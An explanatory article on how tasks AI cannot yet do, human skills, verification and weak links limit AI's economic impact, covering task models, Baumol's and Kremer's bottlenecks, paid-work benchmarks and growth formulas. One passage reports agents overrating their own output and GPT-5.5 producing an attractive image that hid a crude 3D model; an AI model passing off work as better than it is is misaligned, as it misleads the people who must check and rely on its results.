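# How the tasks AI cannot do and the skills people need limit AI's economic impact

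## Tasks, complements and the gap between capability and output

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now finish many tasks faster than skilled people do, yet the output of firms and whole economies has risen far less than those gains would suggest. Computers had a similar effect: a desktop machine today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that a computer can invert a matrix (a routine step in statistics and engineering) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions have not sped up by the same factor, and the calculation is of little use without them.

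US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, both before and after computers arrived, as the economics blog Conversable Economist points out in a discussion of the essay. That steady growth fits Jones's explanation but doesn't prove it. New ideas may also have become harder to find, as Jones (2025) said in the talk *AI and Economic Growth* at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. If so, computers may have kept growth from slowing.

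The gap between what AI can do and what it adds to output is already visible at work. In slides from February 2026, Jones (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, a model that beat every human on a two-hour coding exam set by its maker, Anthropic. That summer Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that 55 percent of workers did not use AI regularly. Another 9 percent said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users in a Gallup survey said they spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. Both surveys rely on workers' own accounts of their time. An hour saved on writing adds to output only if someone puts it to use and the rest of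 the job can keep up.

### The task view of production

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks. A task is a unit of work needed to make a product or service, and a job or a product is a bundle of tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a version of this approach in which either a person or a machine can do each task, and the firm picks whichever is cheaper. Automation means moving a task from labour to capital, the economists' word for machines, software and buildings.

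Suppose a clerk costs 40 dollars an hour and checks ten invoices an hour, so each check costs 4 dollars. The firm won't use software that does the same check for 6 dollars. Once the software's price drops below 4 dollars, the firm automates the checking and the clerk keeps the rest of the job. The switch saves almost nothing at first because the two costs are nearly equal. The savings grow as the software gets cheaper, while the clerk does not get much faster. At 50 cents a check, the firm saves 3.50 dollars on every invoice, but still only on the checking.

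The list of tasks can also grow. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that automation takes work away from people while new tasks bring it back. Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and treat new technology as a new way to do an old task. For example, farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now do it with a satellite-guided tractor. This choice affects how long human tasks would limit AI's economic impact, because a fixed list can run out of them whereas a growing one may not.

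Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs are based on exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) object that the usual exposure indices add up tasks as if they were independent. When tasks depend on one another, these indices overstate how many workers AI will displace.

### Complements, substitutes and how economists measure them

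Two tasks are complements when more of one is worth little without the other, as with washing and drying clothes. If a household's washing machine and tumble dryer each take an hour per load, running both produces one dry load an hour. If the household buys a washer that finishes in six minutes, it still gets one dry load an hour, and wet clothes pile up in front of the dryer. Drying is the bottleneck task, or "weak link", because other work depends on it and it limits the total for as long as it stays slow. A clothes line and a dryer are substitutes, since either gets the clothes dry.

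The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In the laundry example σ is zero, because no amount of washing replaces drying. When σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace another entirely. When it is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti point out that total output then stays finite even if the output of every task but one is infinite.

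Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which give estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds on σ, because firms can move whole tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

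Cost shares are a second piece of evidence. The cost share of a set of tasks is the part of total production cost, or of GDP, that pays for them; software, for example, accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share would rise as its price fell, because buyers would shift their spending towards it. Computers' share of US private business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but it has fallen to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computers are now widespread. Jones and Tonetti take the fall as a sign that σ is below 1. The earlier rise is consistent with this, because in the task model a machine's share grows while it takes over new tasks and shrinks when it only gets cheaper at old ones.

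Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that remains after economists subtract the contribution of extra labour and capital. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours worked by 1 percent and capital by 2 percent. If labour receives 65 percent of income and capital 35 percent, roughly the US averages since 1950, the extra inputs account for 1.35 points of growth (0.65 + 0.70) and TFP growth is the other 1.65. In Jones and Tonetti's data, TFP in US private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. In the computer industry it grew by 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017. Even rapid TFP growth in one industry raises the total only a little if that industry's share of costs is small.

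Pass-through is the share of a gain on one task that shows up in final output. It is zero for the fast washer and between zero and one for most office work. If a report takes ten hours, four of them spent drafting, and AI halves the drafting time, the report takes eight hours. A 50 percent saving on the task becomes a 20 percent saving on the product, so two-fifths of the gain passes through. If the report then waits a week for a manager's signature, the client may not notice the two hours saved.

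### Baumol, Kremer and the step to AI

The idea is much older than modern AI. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it hardly can. The buyer of an air conditioner doesn't know or care how much labour went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the labour. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour each, and using fewer players would spoil the performance. But the players' wages have to roughly keep up with factory wages, or they would eventually leave for other work. If factory productivity and wages both grow by 2 percent a year, a factory good costs the same to make after 35 years and the quintet costs twice as much. Economists call this rise in relative cost Baumol's cost disease.

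What it does to growth depends on how buyers react, which is where σ comes in. Suppose they insist on the same mix of goods and services whatever the prices (σ of zero). Workers then have to drift from factories into services, and Baumol showed that total output grows at the rate

$$\frac{r}{1+Ke^{rt}}$$

where $r$ is productivity growth in the factories, $t$ is time in years and $K$ is the number of service workers per factory worker at the start. With $r$ at 2 percent and an even split of workers, growth begins at 1 percent a year. After 35 years it is down to about 0.66 percent and after a century to 0.24 percent, by which time 88 percent of workers are in services. If buyers instead keep the split of their spending constant (σ of 1), workers stay where they are and services become an ever smaller part of what people consume. Baumol thought fine handmade pottery and the running of stately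 homes had already gone that way.

*Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) reports strong empirical support for the model's predictions. The chapter also notes that Baumol did not think the disease was fatal, because a growing economy can afford to spend a rising share of its income on health care and education. The 1967 article already contains a way out, which is that technology can bypass a bottleneck without speeding it up. Recording and broadcasting did not make a quintet on stage more productive, but they gave listeners a close substitute for the concert that required a tiny fraction of the labour.

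While Baumol's argument concerns cost, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) concerns mistakes. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its rubber seals, called O-rings, malfunctioned in cold weather. In Kremer's model, each worker's quality is the fraction of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task, and these fractions multiply. Ten tasks at 95 percent each leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent of the value. If a machine does one of the tasks perfectly, the figure rises only to 63 percent.

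Multiplication also makes improving a weak task more valuable as the other tasks get better, which matters a good deal for AI. If one of ten tasks improves from 50 to 95 percent quality, the product gains 28 points of value when the other nine are at 95 percent and 45 points when they are perfect. Multiplying qualities corresponds to a σ of 1, so Kremer's bottleneck has a different source from Baumol's. No quality can exceed 100 percent, and Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, so the product can never be better than its worst task. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Jones (2010) used the weakest-link idea to help explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest.

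In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017, published in book form in 2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones put Baumol's argument into the task model. They treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation and assume σ is below 1. Each newly automated task then raises the share of income that goes to machines, while cheaper machine work lowers it. Machines can end up doing nearly every task while people still earn most of the income by doing the rest. Growth, they write, depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

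The bottleneck on output need not be human labor. Computing speed has risen about 100-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get. Even a superhuman AI would be subject to that limit if it needed electricity.

### Four limits, and the case that they only delay

Several different things could hold AI's gains back at work, and they call for different remedies:

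- Some tasks AI cannot yet do, or cannot do cheaply enough. Better models and robots would remove this limit.
- People differ in interaction skill, the ability to instruct an AI system, judge its answers and apply them. Training and practice help here, as do systems that need less instruction. The very uneven savings in the survey by Lazer and colleagues might reflect skill, but they might equally reflect which jobs have suitable tasks.
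- Someone has to establish that an AI output is correct and fit for use. This verification takes human time, and more output means more of it unless checking also gets faster.
- Work passes through an order of steps, handoffs and approvals that firms designed for people. People at 58 companies told interviewers for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. All 58 were customers of Anthropic, so they say little about firms that tried AI and gave up.

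Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy. According to Jones, this was partly because factories needed new layouts and firms needed new ways of organising before they could benefit from the technology.

The rival view accepts most of this but holds that the limits are temporary. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, expects general-purpose robots that match a typical human worker by around 2030, and reads Jones's model as putting them in the 2040s or later. By the post's account, about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks move to machines each year in that model, so people would still do half of them 34 years from now. The author thinks the historical record behind that rate misses a recent change in AI systems, which used to learn one task at a time but now apply what they learn to other tasks. The post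 argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

The blogger is right that full automation removes the limit set by human labour, and Aghion and colleagues agree. But the claim about σ goes too far, because the blogger expects energy to be among the limits after 2030, and how much scarce energy holds back output still depends on how well other inputs can replace it. The date is also less certain than the logic. Much of the post's evidence concerns cognitive work, such as the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, and extending it to wiring a house or nursing a patient is a forecast.

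Jones doesn't claim that the limits are permanent either, and points out in the slides that changes can still be very large in the end even if they take 30 years instead of 5. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will take over the last human tasks, and whether it will do so one by one or nearly all at once.

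## Which work AI still cannot do

Work can stay with people for different reasons. AI may be unable to do it, as with pruning a tree. AI may succeed only some of the time, as with designing an advert. Or AI may do the work well but go unused because of a legal rule, the price or a missing software connection. A better robot would help with pruning and a better model with designing adverts, but neither would change a legal rule.

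Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are a poor guide to which of these applies. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that test designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty to compare new models with old ones, not with people. Developers also sometimes train a model for the test. Several groups have therefore built tests from real jobs, including work that clients had already paid for.

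### Tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the product that a professional delivered. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

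An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a series of steps with little human input, gets the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators then compare the two products and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

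The best agent scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index when it came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise may come from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the first agents could spend up to 30 dollars per project. Fable 5 could spend 150 dollars and had a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so today's best score is probably higher.

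Of the early failures that Scale Labs analysed, 46 percent involved amateurish work and 36 percent involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. In others, a house's design changed from one view to the next.

The index leaves out physical work, tutoring, customer service, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. Every brief contains enough information to finish the job, which real clients don't always provide. The set of projects is also fixed, while OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows. Only 10 of the 240 projects are public, which keeps developers from training on the rest but makes the scores hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

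AI looks much more capable on OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 knowledge-work occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In one, described in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, investment bankers map the competitors in last-mile delivery. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

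In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led on 220 GDPval tasks, winning or tying against a human expert 47.6 percent of the time, as Axios reported in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It gave no GDPval result for its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes (2026) article on that model's test scores. A win or tie means that the AI's work was at least as good as one expert's attempt, but a client may still need to check it before using it. GDPval also leaves out the changes that clients ask for after seeing a draft.

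GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85 percent of GDPval comparisons but on 6 percent of freelance projects. Neither figure measures the share of all work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues attribute high scores on GDPval to its tasks, which draw on writing, web search and administration, skills that many professions share. The freelance projects more often require an agent to operate design, video or audio software and deliver a complete product.

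The research group Epoch AI took a third approach and tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 of its tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and held them to the standard it applies to its staff. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the points on average. Hong tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and still none met the employee standard. Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, but they are closer to an actual job than the tasks in either of the larger tests.

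All of these figures depend on how the test is set up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model a score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran its own version and got 69 percent. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.0 percent of that exam, a test of long professional tasks, in June. But OpenAI's September table gives Fable 5 48.7 percent on the same exam.

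The choice of tasks matters just as much. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and trading, and the best model scored 12 percent. They wanted a test that would be hard for the strongest models, so we can't infer from the low score how much of a chip designer's ordinary week AI could handle.

### Why some kinds of work resist

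In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The definition leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and, as Mollick admits, most jobs. Even among the tasks it covers, Mollick found many with parts where the model does much worse than people.

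**Physical work** is the largest gap, and the tests of paid work leave it out. In a March 2026 study of the labour market, Anthropic found that 30 percent of US workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and lifeguards, have jobs whose tasks hardly ever appear in the use of Claude. A language model can tell a mechanic how to change a clutch, but automating the job would take a robot that has good hands, can deal with a rusted bolt and is sold at a price the garage can afford. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in written work, because a broken gearbox has to be repaired or replaced.

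Planning physical actions may be the easier part. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75 on an early robotics test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The company is already adding harder tasks. These scores are still far from showing that a robot could do a mechanic's job for a day, let alone cheaply.

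**Long projects with unclear goals** are hard for AI mainly because the goals are unclear. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate does not fall as projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety reports that current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. Vague or changing instructions are a separate problem. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a mid-task correction as a new goal and stopped following the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra is better at following both.

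A test called ORGWorld comes closer to this part of office life. It puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the organisation's rules still apply. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The best models can therefore do this work, but not reliably. Even Fable 5.2 failed to complete about three days in ten, and an employee with that record would need close supervision.

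**Knowledge held inside a firm** plays little part in most tests, because the designers give the model everything it needs. A new accountant has to find out why one customer gets a special discount, or which manager really approves refunds. An agent with access to old emails could find some of the answers there, but others were never written down. Epoch's tasks required models to gather context, which may be one reason the best models fell short. But the tasks also tested design and research judgment, so the average score doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from missing knowledge.

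Better models may not be enough for AI to take over work that needs **trust or legal responsibility**. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills at a pharmacy. Researchers rated this as a task that a language model could do at least twice as fast, but Anthropic found no sign of anyone using Claude for it. Part of a pharmacist's job is to be the licensed person who answers for mistakes. Similarly, AI can help draft a client's legal argument, but only someone with the right to appear in court can present it there. A change in the rules, or a company willing to accept the liability, would move this work to machines.

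**Work whose quality is hard to check** is harder to train AI to do. During training, a computer can check a model's answers to a million programming problems by running them, but a person has to look at each attempt at an advert or a research plan, and people may disagree. Automated judges can't yet reliably replace those people. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, while people had passed 6.3 percent. It did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for tracking progress.

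### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be reliably checked, and on open-ended ones. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show such a gap. The model scores 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 50.0 percent on the company's internal design tasks. Those scores are 14.6 points higher than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's in mathematics and 2.6 points higher in design. Artificial Analysis found a similar split in its test of long office assignments, where Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse.

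The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Scores have risen quickly on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, where people judge the results. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in about eight months, and the best GDPval score rose from 47.6 to 84.9 percent in seven. A test at 97.6 percent has almost no room left to improve, so the gap in percentage points will shrink even if AI keeps improving faster at mathematics than at design.

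Tasks that are easy to check can still be hard for AI. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, which a computer can confirm by running the attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeds 42.4 percent of the time. Kapoor and colleagues are right about the current gap, but these results don't establish whether it is growing or shrinking.

### How errors build up over many steps

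An agent can be good at every step of a job and still fail at the whole job. Suppose it handles an insurance claim in ten steps, such as reading the claim, finding the policy and checking the dates, and each step depends on the one before. If each step goes right 95 percent of the time, all ten go right only about 60 percent of the time, because the probabilities multiply, as in Kremer's model. With 20 steps the chance falls to 36 percent, and with 50 steps to 8 percent. To get all ten steps right 95 percent of the time, the agent would have to get each one right about 99.5 percent of the time.

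Scores that give partial credit can hide how often AI fails to complete a whole task. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Artificial Analysis counts only attempts that meet every criterion, and the best model scores 33.4 percent. If each task had ten independent criteria, a model could get that score by meeting each one about 90 percent of the time.

The 60 percent figure assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An agent that checks its own work can do much better. Let $p$ be the reliability of a step and $c$ the share of errors that the agent notices. If it repeats each step it knows to be wrong once, with the same reliability, the step succeeds with probability

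$$p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

With $p$ at 95 percent and $c$ at 80 percent, each step succeeds 98.8 percent of the time and all ten succeed 89 percent of the time. If the agent notices only half its errors, the figure is 77 percent. (This supposes that it never throws away good work by mistake.)

So a great deal depends on $c$, which varies with the kind of work. Software that crashes or a column that doesn't add up clearly signals an error to the agent. The agent gets no such signal when it has misunderstood what the client wanted, and it may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work.

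The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own output, and that a separate critic agent improved the results. Its experience with the automated judge suggests that such criticism is not always reliable. Even if the judge recognised every good GPT-5.5 project, about 65 percent of the projects it passed were ones people had rejected. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, so a reviewer that looked only at the picture would miss that the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

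The calculation also changes when errors are not independent. Suppose an agent completely misreads 5 percent of claims and handles the rest perfectly. Each step still goes right 95 percent of the time on average, but 95 percent of the claims now come out right too, because the errors all fall on the same few claims. That is better for the firm than 60 percent, although the agent's own checks are likely to miss errors of this kind.

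Success rates on freelance projects stay flat as the projects get longer, which is another reason not to take the simple formula too literally. If every extra hour of human work meant more steps for the agent at the same risk, longer projects would fail more often. The Center for AI Safety notes that longer tasks do fail more often in coding. Across very different kinds of work, though, whether an agent can do the hardest step at all seems to matter more.

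### What AI could do and what people use it for

In a March 2026 study, Anthropic tried to measure the work that AI could do but doesn't. It started from exposure ratings Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic then looked at which feasible tasks show up often enough in work-related use of Claude to count. It gave full weight to tasks that people hand over completely and half weight to those where Claude assists. It called the result observed exposure.

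Computing and mathematical occupations have a theoretical exposure of 94 percent but an observed exposure of 33 percent. Observed exposure is much higher in some individual occupations, at 75 percent for computer programmers and 67 percent for data entry workers.

Part of the 61-point gap comes from the way Anthropic built the measure. If people used Claude as an assistant on every feasible task but handed none over to it, observed exposure would be about half the theoretical figure. The measure also leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. The theoretical ratings have the opposite effect and make the gap smaller. They date from early 2023, before agents could operate a computer for hours, and the share of tasks that AI could speed up is surely larger now.

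The ratings seem to show the limits of what people use AI for fairly well, since 97 percent of the tasks Anthropic observed were ones Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. They are much less informative about which feasible tasks people actually give to AI. Anthropic's explanations for why some are left out include model limitations, legal constraints, special software and the need for a person to check the result. Price is another reason, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

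Usage data alone can't separate these causes, because the records look the same whether AI does a task badly or nobody has tried using it. Test scores help a little. Models now match professionals on most of GDPval's office tasks, so where people still do similar work, the reason is more likely to be rules, price, checking or habit than AI's inability. In animation or 3D design, inability is enough to explain low use, since the best published automation rate across all freelance projects is 15.8 percent.

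## How much a few unautomated tasks hold output down

If AI did every desk job instantly and for free, the economy would still need nurses, roofers and drivers, and the amount of work they do would limit how much richer people could get. Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for that limit. It uses only two numbers, the cost share of the tasks that AI takes over and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

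### From a cost share to a gain in output

Economists often describe complementary tasks with a CES production function, which is one where the elasticity of substitution is constant. Divide all tasks into those that AI will automate and the rest, and call the output of the two groups $X_a$ and $X_r$. Total output $Y$ then satisfies

$$Y^{-k} = a\,X_a^{-k} + b\,X_r^{-k}, \qquad k=\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

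where $a$ and $b$ are fixed weights for how important each group is. When σ is below 1, $k$ is positive, so a term shrinks as its tasks become more plentiful. The scarce tasks end up making up most of the right-hand side.

Nobody can observe the weights, but cost shares contain the same information. In a competitive market, a task earns what a little more of it would add to output. It follows that the automated tasks' share of total cost is

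$$s = a\left(\frac{X_a}{Y}\right)^{-k}$$

and that the other tasks have the remaining share, $1-s$. Now suppose AI makes the automated tasks $m$ times as productive, while $X_r$ stays where it was. The first term shrinks by a factor of $m^{-k}$, the second doesn't change, and output grows by the factor

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left[(1-s) + s\,m^{-k}\right]^{-1/k}$$

If $m$ becomes infinite, the automated tasks drop out of the brackets altogether, which leaves Jones and Tonetti's result:

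$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The first example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP. If every task that software now does became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by 0.9 percent with σ at 0.3. In May 2026, Jones told a Stanford audience that, as a rule of thumb, an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule holds only for small shares and a σ close to 0.5.

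The example also holds fixed which tasks software does. Better software can take over work that people do now and speed up research, so 2 percent is not a forecast of what coding agents will add to the economy.

The second example is all cognitive work. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely at a computer, so $s$ is one-third. With σ at 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive raises GDP by about 18 percent (closer to 19 without rounding).

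The estimated gain depends heavily on σ. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a slide deck from January, used a σ of 0.5 and got a gain of 50 percent. According to the slides, spreading that gain over a decade would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth, and the boost would then end. By March, Jones and Tonetti had lowered σ to 0.3. Bayesian Investor, writing in July, gives the model's σ as 0.2, which would cut the gain to 11 percent.

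Jones and Tonetti also consider a future in which people permanently keep 5 percent of tasks. If those tasks account for 5 percent of costs, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent multiplies output by only 3.6 when σ is 0.3, and by 20 when σ is 0.5.

### When people move to the tasks that remain

All these results hold $X_r$ fixed, which amounts to assuming that a programmer whose work AI takes over does not become a nurse or an electrician, and adds nothing to the tasks that are still scarce. Jones and Tonetti assume this to keep the example simple, but when they account for past growth in the same paper, they let labour concentrate on the tasks that machines haven't taken.

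Their two examples are easy to rework with movement, though the paper doesn't do so. Suppose that everyone and everything freed from the automated tasks moves to the others and is just as productive there. The remaining tasks used to get a fraction $1-s$ of all inputs and now get all of them, so $X_r$ grows by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. Output grows by that factor on top of the earlier gain, and the exponent rises by one:

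$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

For cognitive work with σ at 0.3, the gain is now about 78 percent instead of 18.

This is too generous in one respect, because only half of the remaining two-thirds of GDP pays for labour. The other half pays for machines, buildings and other capital. Former lawyers can learn to install wiring, but retraining them doesn't add capital. If the freed workers double physical labour and the capital stock stays the same, output rises by about 48 percent. It would rise further as firms built more equipment for the new workers to use.

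A finite improvement works in the same way. Take an economy where AI makes half of all tasks, by cost, ten times as productive, with σ at 0.5. If nobody moves, output grows by a factor of 1.82. If inputs can move freely, the factor is

$$\left[(1-s)+s\,m^{-(1-\sigma)}\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} = \left[0.5+0.5\times 10^{-0.5}\right]^{-2} \approx 2.31$$

and about half of the people and machines in the automated tasks leave for the others. With infinite productivity, the factors are 2 without movement and 4 with it. So a tenfold improvement already brings most of what an infinite one could if people stay put, but much less of it if they move.

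The table gives the factor by which output grows when the automated tasks become infinitely productive. The first number in each cell applies if no inputs move, and the second applies if all of them do.

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.02 / 1.04 | 1.05 / 1.07 |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.19 / 1.78 | 1.50 / 2.25 | 2.58 / 3.86 |
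| Half | 1.35 / 2.69 | 2 / 4 | 5.0 / 10.1 |
| 95% | 3.6 / 72 | 20 / 400 | 1,090 / 21,700 |

Whether workers can move into the remaining tasks matters most when AI has automated nearly everything. When those tasks account for 5 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, output grows 3.6-fold if no other workers move into them, and 72-fold if everyone else does.

The fast washing machine and the ten-hour report from earlier differ in this way. The washer's spare time can't be used for drying, but the writer can spend the two hours saved on each report on the next one, and so finishes 25 percent more reports.

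In the tenfold example, if workers don't move between tasks, a person in the remaining tasks would earn ten times as much as a similar person in the automated ones. That gap would draw people into the remaining tasks, unless the need for retraining, a licence or physical strength kept them out. US farming once employed much of the population but now makes up only 1 or 2 percent of GDP, and the descendants of farm workers do other things. That move took generations, so the lower number in each pair is probably the better guide for the first years after a sudden burst of automation.

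### Small improvements and large ones

Neither σ nor movement makes much difference when the improvement is small. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a small productivity gain in one activity of an efficient economy raises total output by the gain times the activity's sales as a share of GDP. In the task model, that share is the cost share $s$. A 1 percent improvement in half of all tasks therefore raises output by 0.5 percent, whatever σ is.

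This works because prices measure what a little more of each thing is worth. Firms have also already placed their workers and machines so that the last hour of each is worth about the same everywhere, so moving a few of them changes almost nothing.

Hulten's theorem is accurate enough for most AI gains that economists can measure so far. Suppose AI makes tasks worth 5 percent of costs a third more productive. The theorem gives a gain of 1.4 percent, while the full formula gives 1.3 percent with σ at 0.5 and no movement. Near-term forecasts that multiply savings by cost shares, as Acemoglu's does, therefore depend much more on those savings and shares than on σ.

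The theorem is inaccurate for large gains. Applied to the tenfold improvement in half of all tasks, it would multiply output by about 3.2, while the true factor is 1.82 if nobody moves and 2.31 if inputs move freely. The theorem treats the cost share of the improved tasks as constant, which is correct only when σ is exactly 1. In this example, the share falls as the tasks get cheaper, from 50 percent to 9 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second, so each further improvement applies to a smaller part of the economy.

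Baqaee and Farhi (2019) compare Walmart and electricity in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. Each has sales worth roughly 4 percent of US GDP, so by Hulten's theorem the same shock to either would reduce output equally. But losing electricity would do more damage, because factories can't run without it, while shoppers can go to another store. If an input with a 4 percent share has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, losing nine-tenths of it cuts output by 26 percent, while having ten times as much of it adds less than 4 percent.

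Baqaee and Farhi estimated how much the oil crises of the 1970s reduced world output. Hulten's theorem, which holds oil's share of spending fixed, gives a loss of 0.23 percent. Allowing that share to change raised their estimate to 0.61 percent. They also calculate that the growing share of sectors with slow productivity growth (Baumol's cost disease) reduced cumulative US total factor productivity growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

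Jones points out that weak links slow down AI's benefits but could speed up its harms, because someone using AI to bring down the financial system would only have to break one link.

### How low is σ?

Nobody records the price of a task, so economists mostly estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which do have prices. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 0.5.

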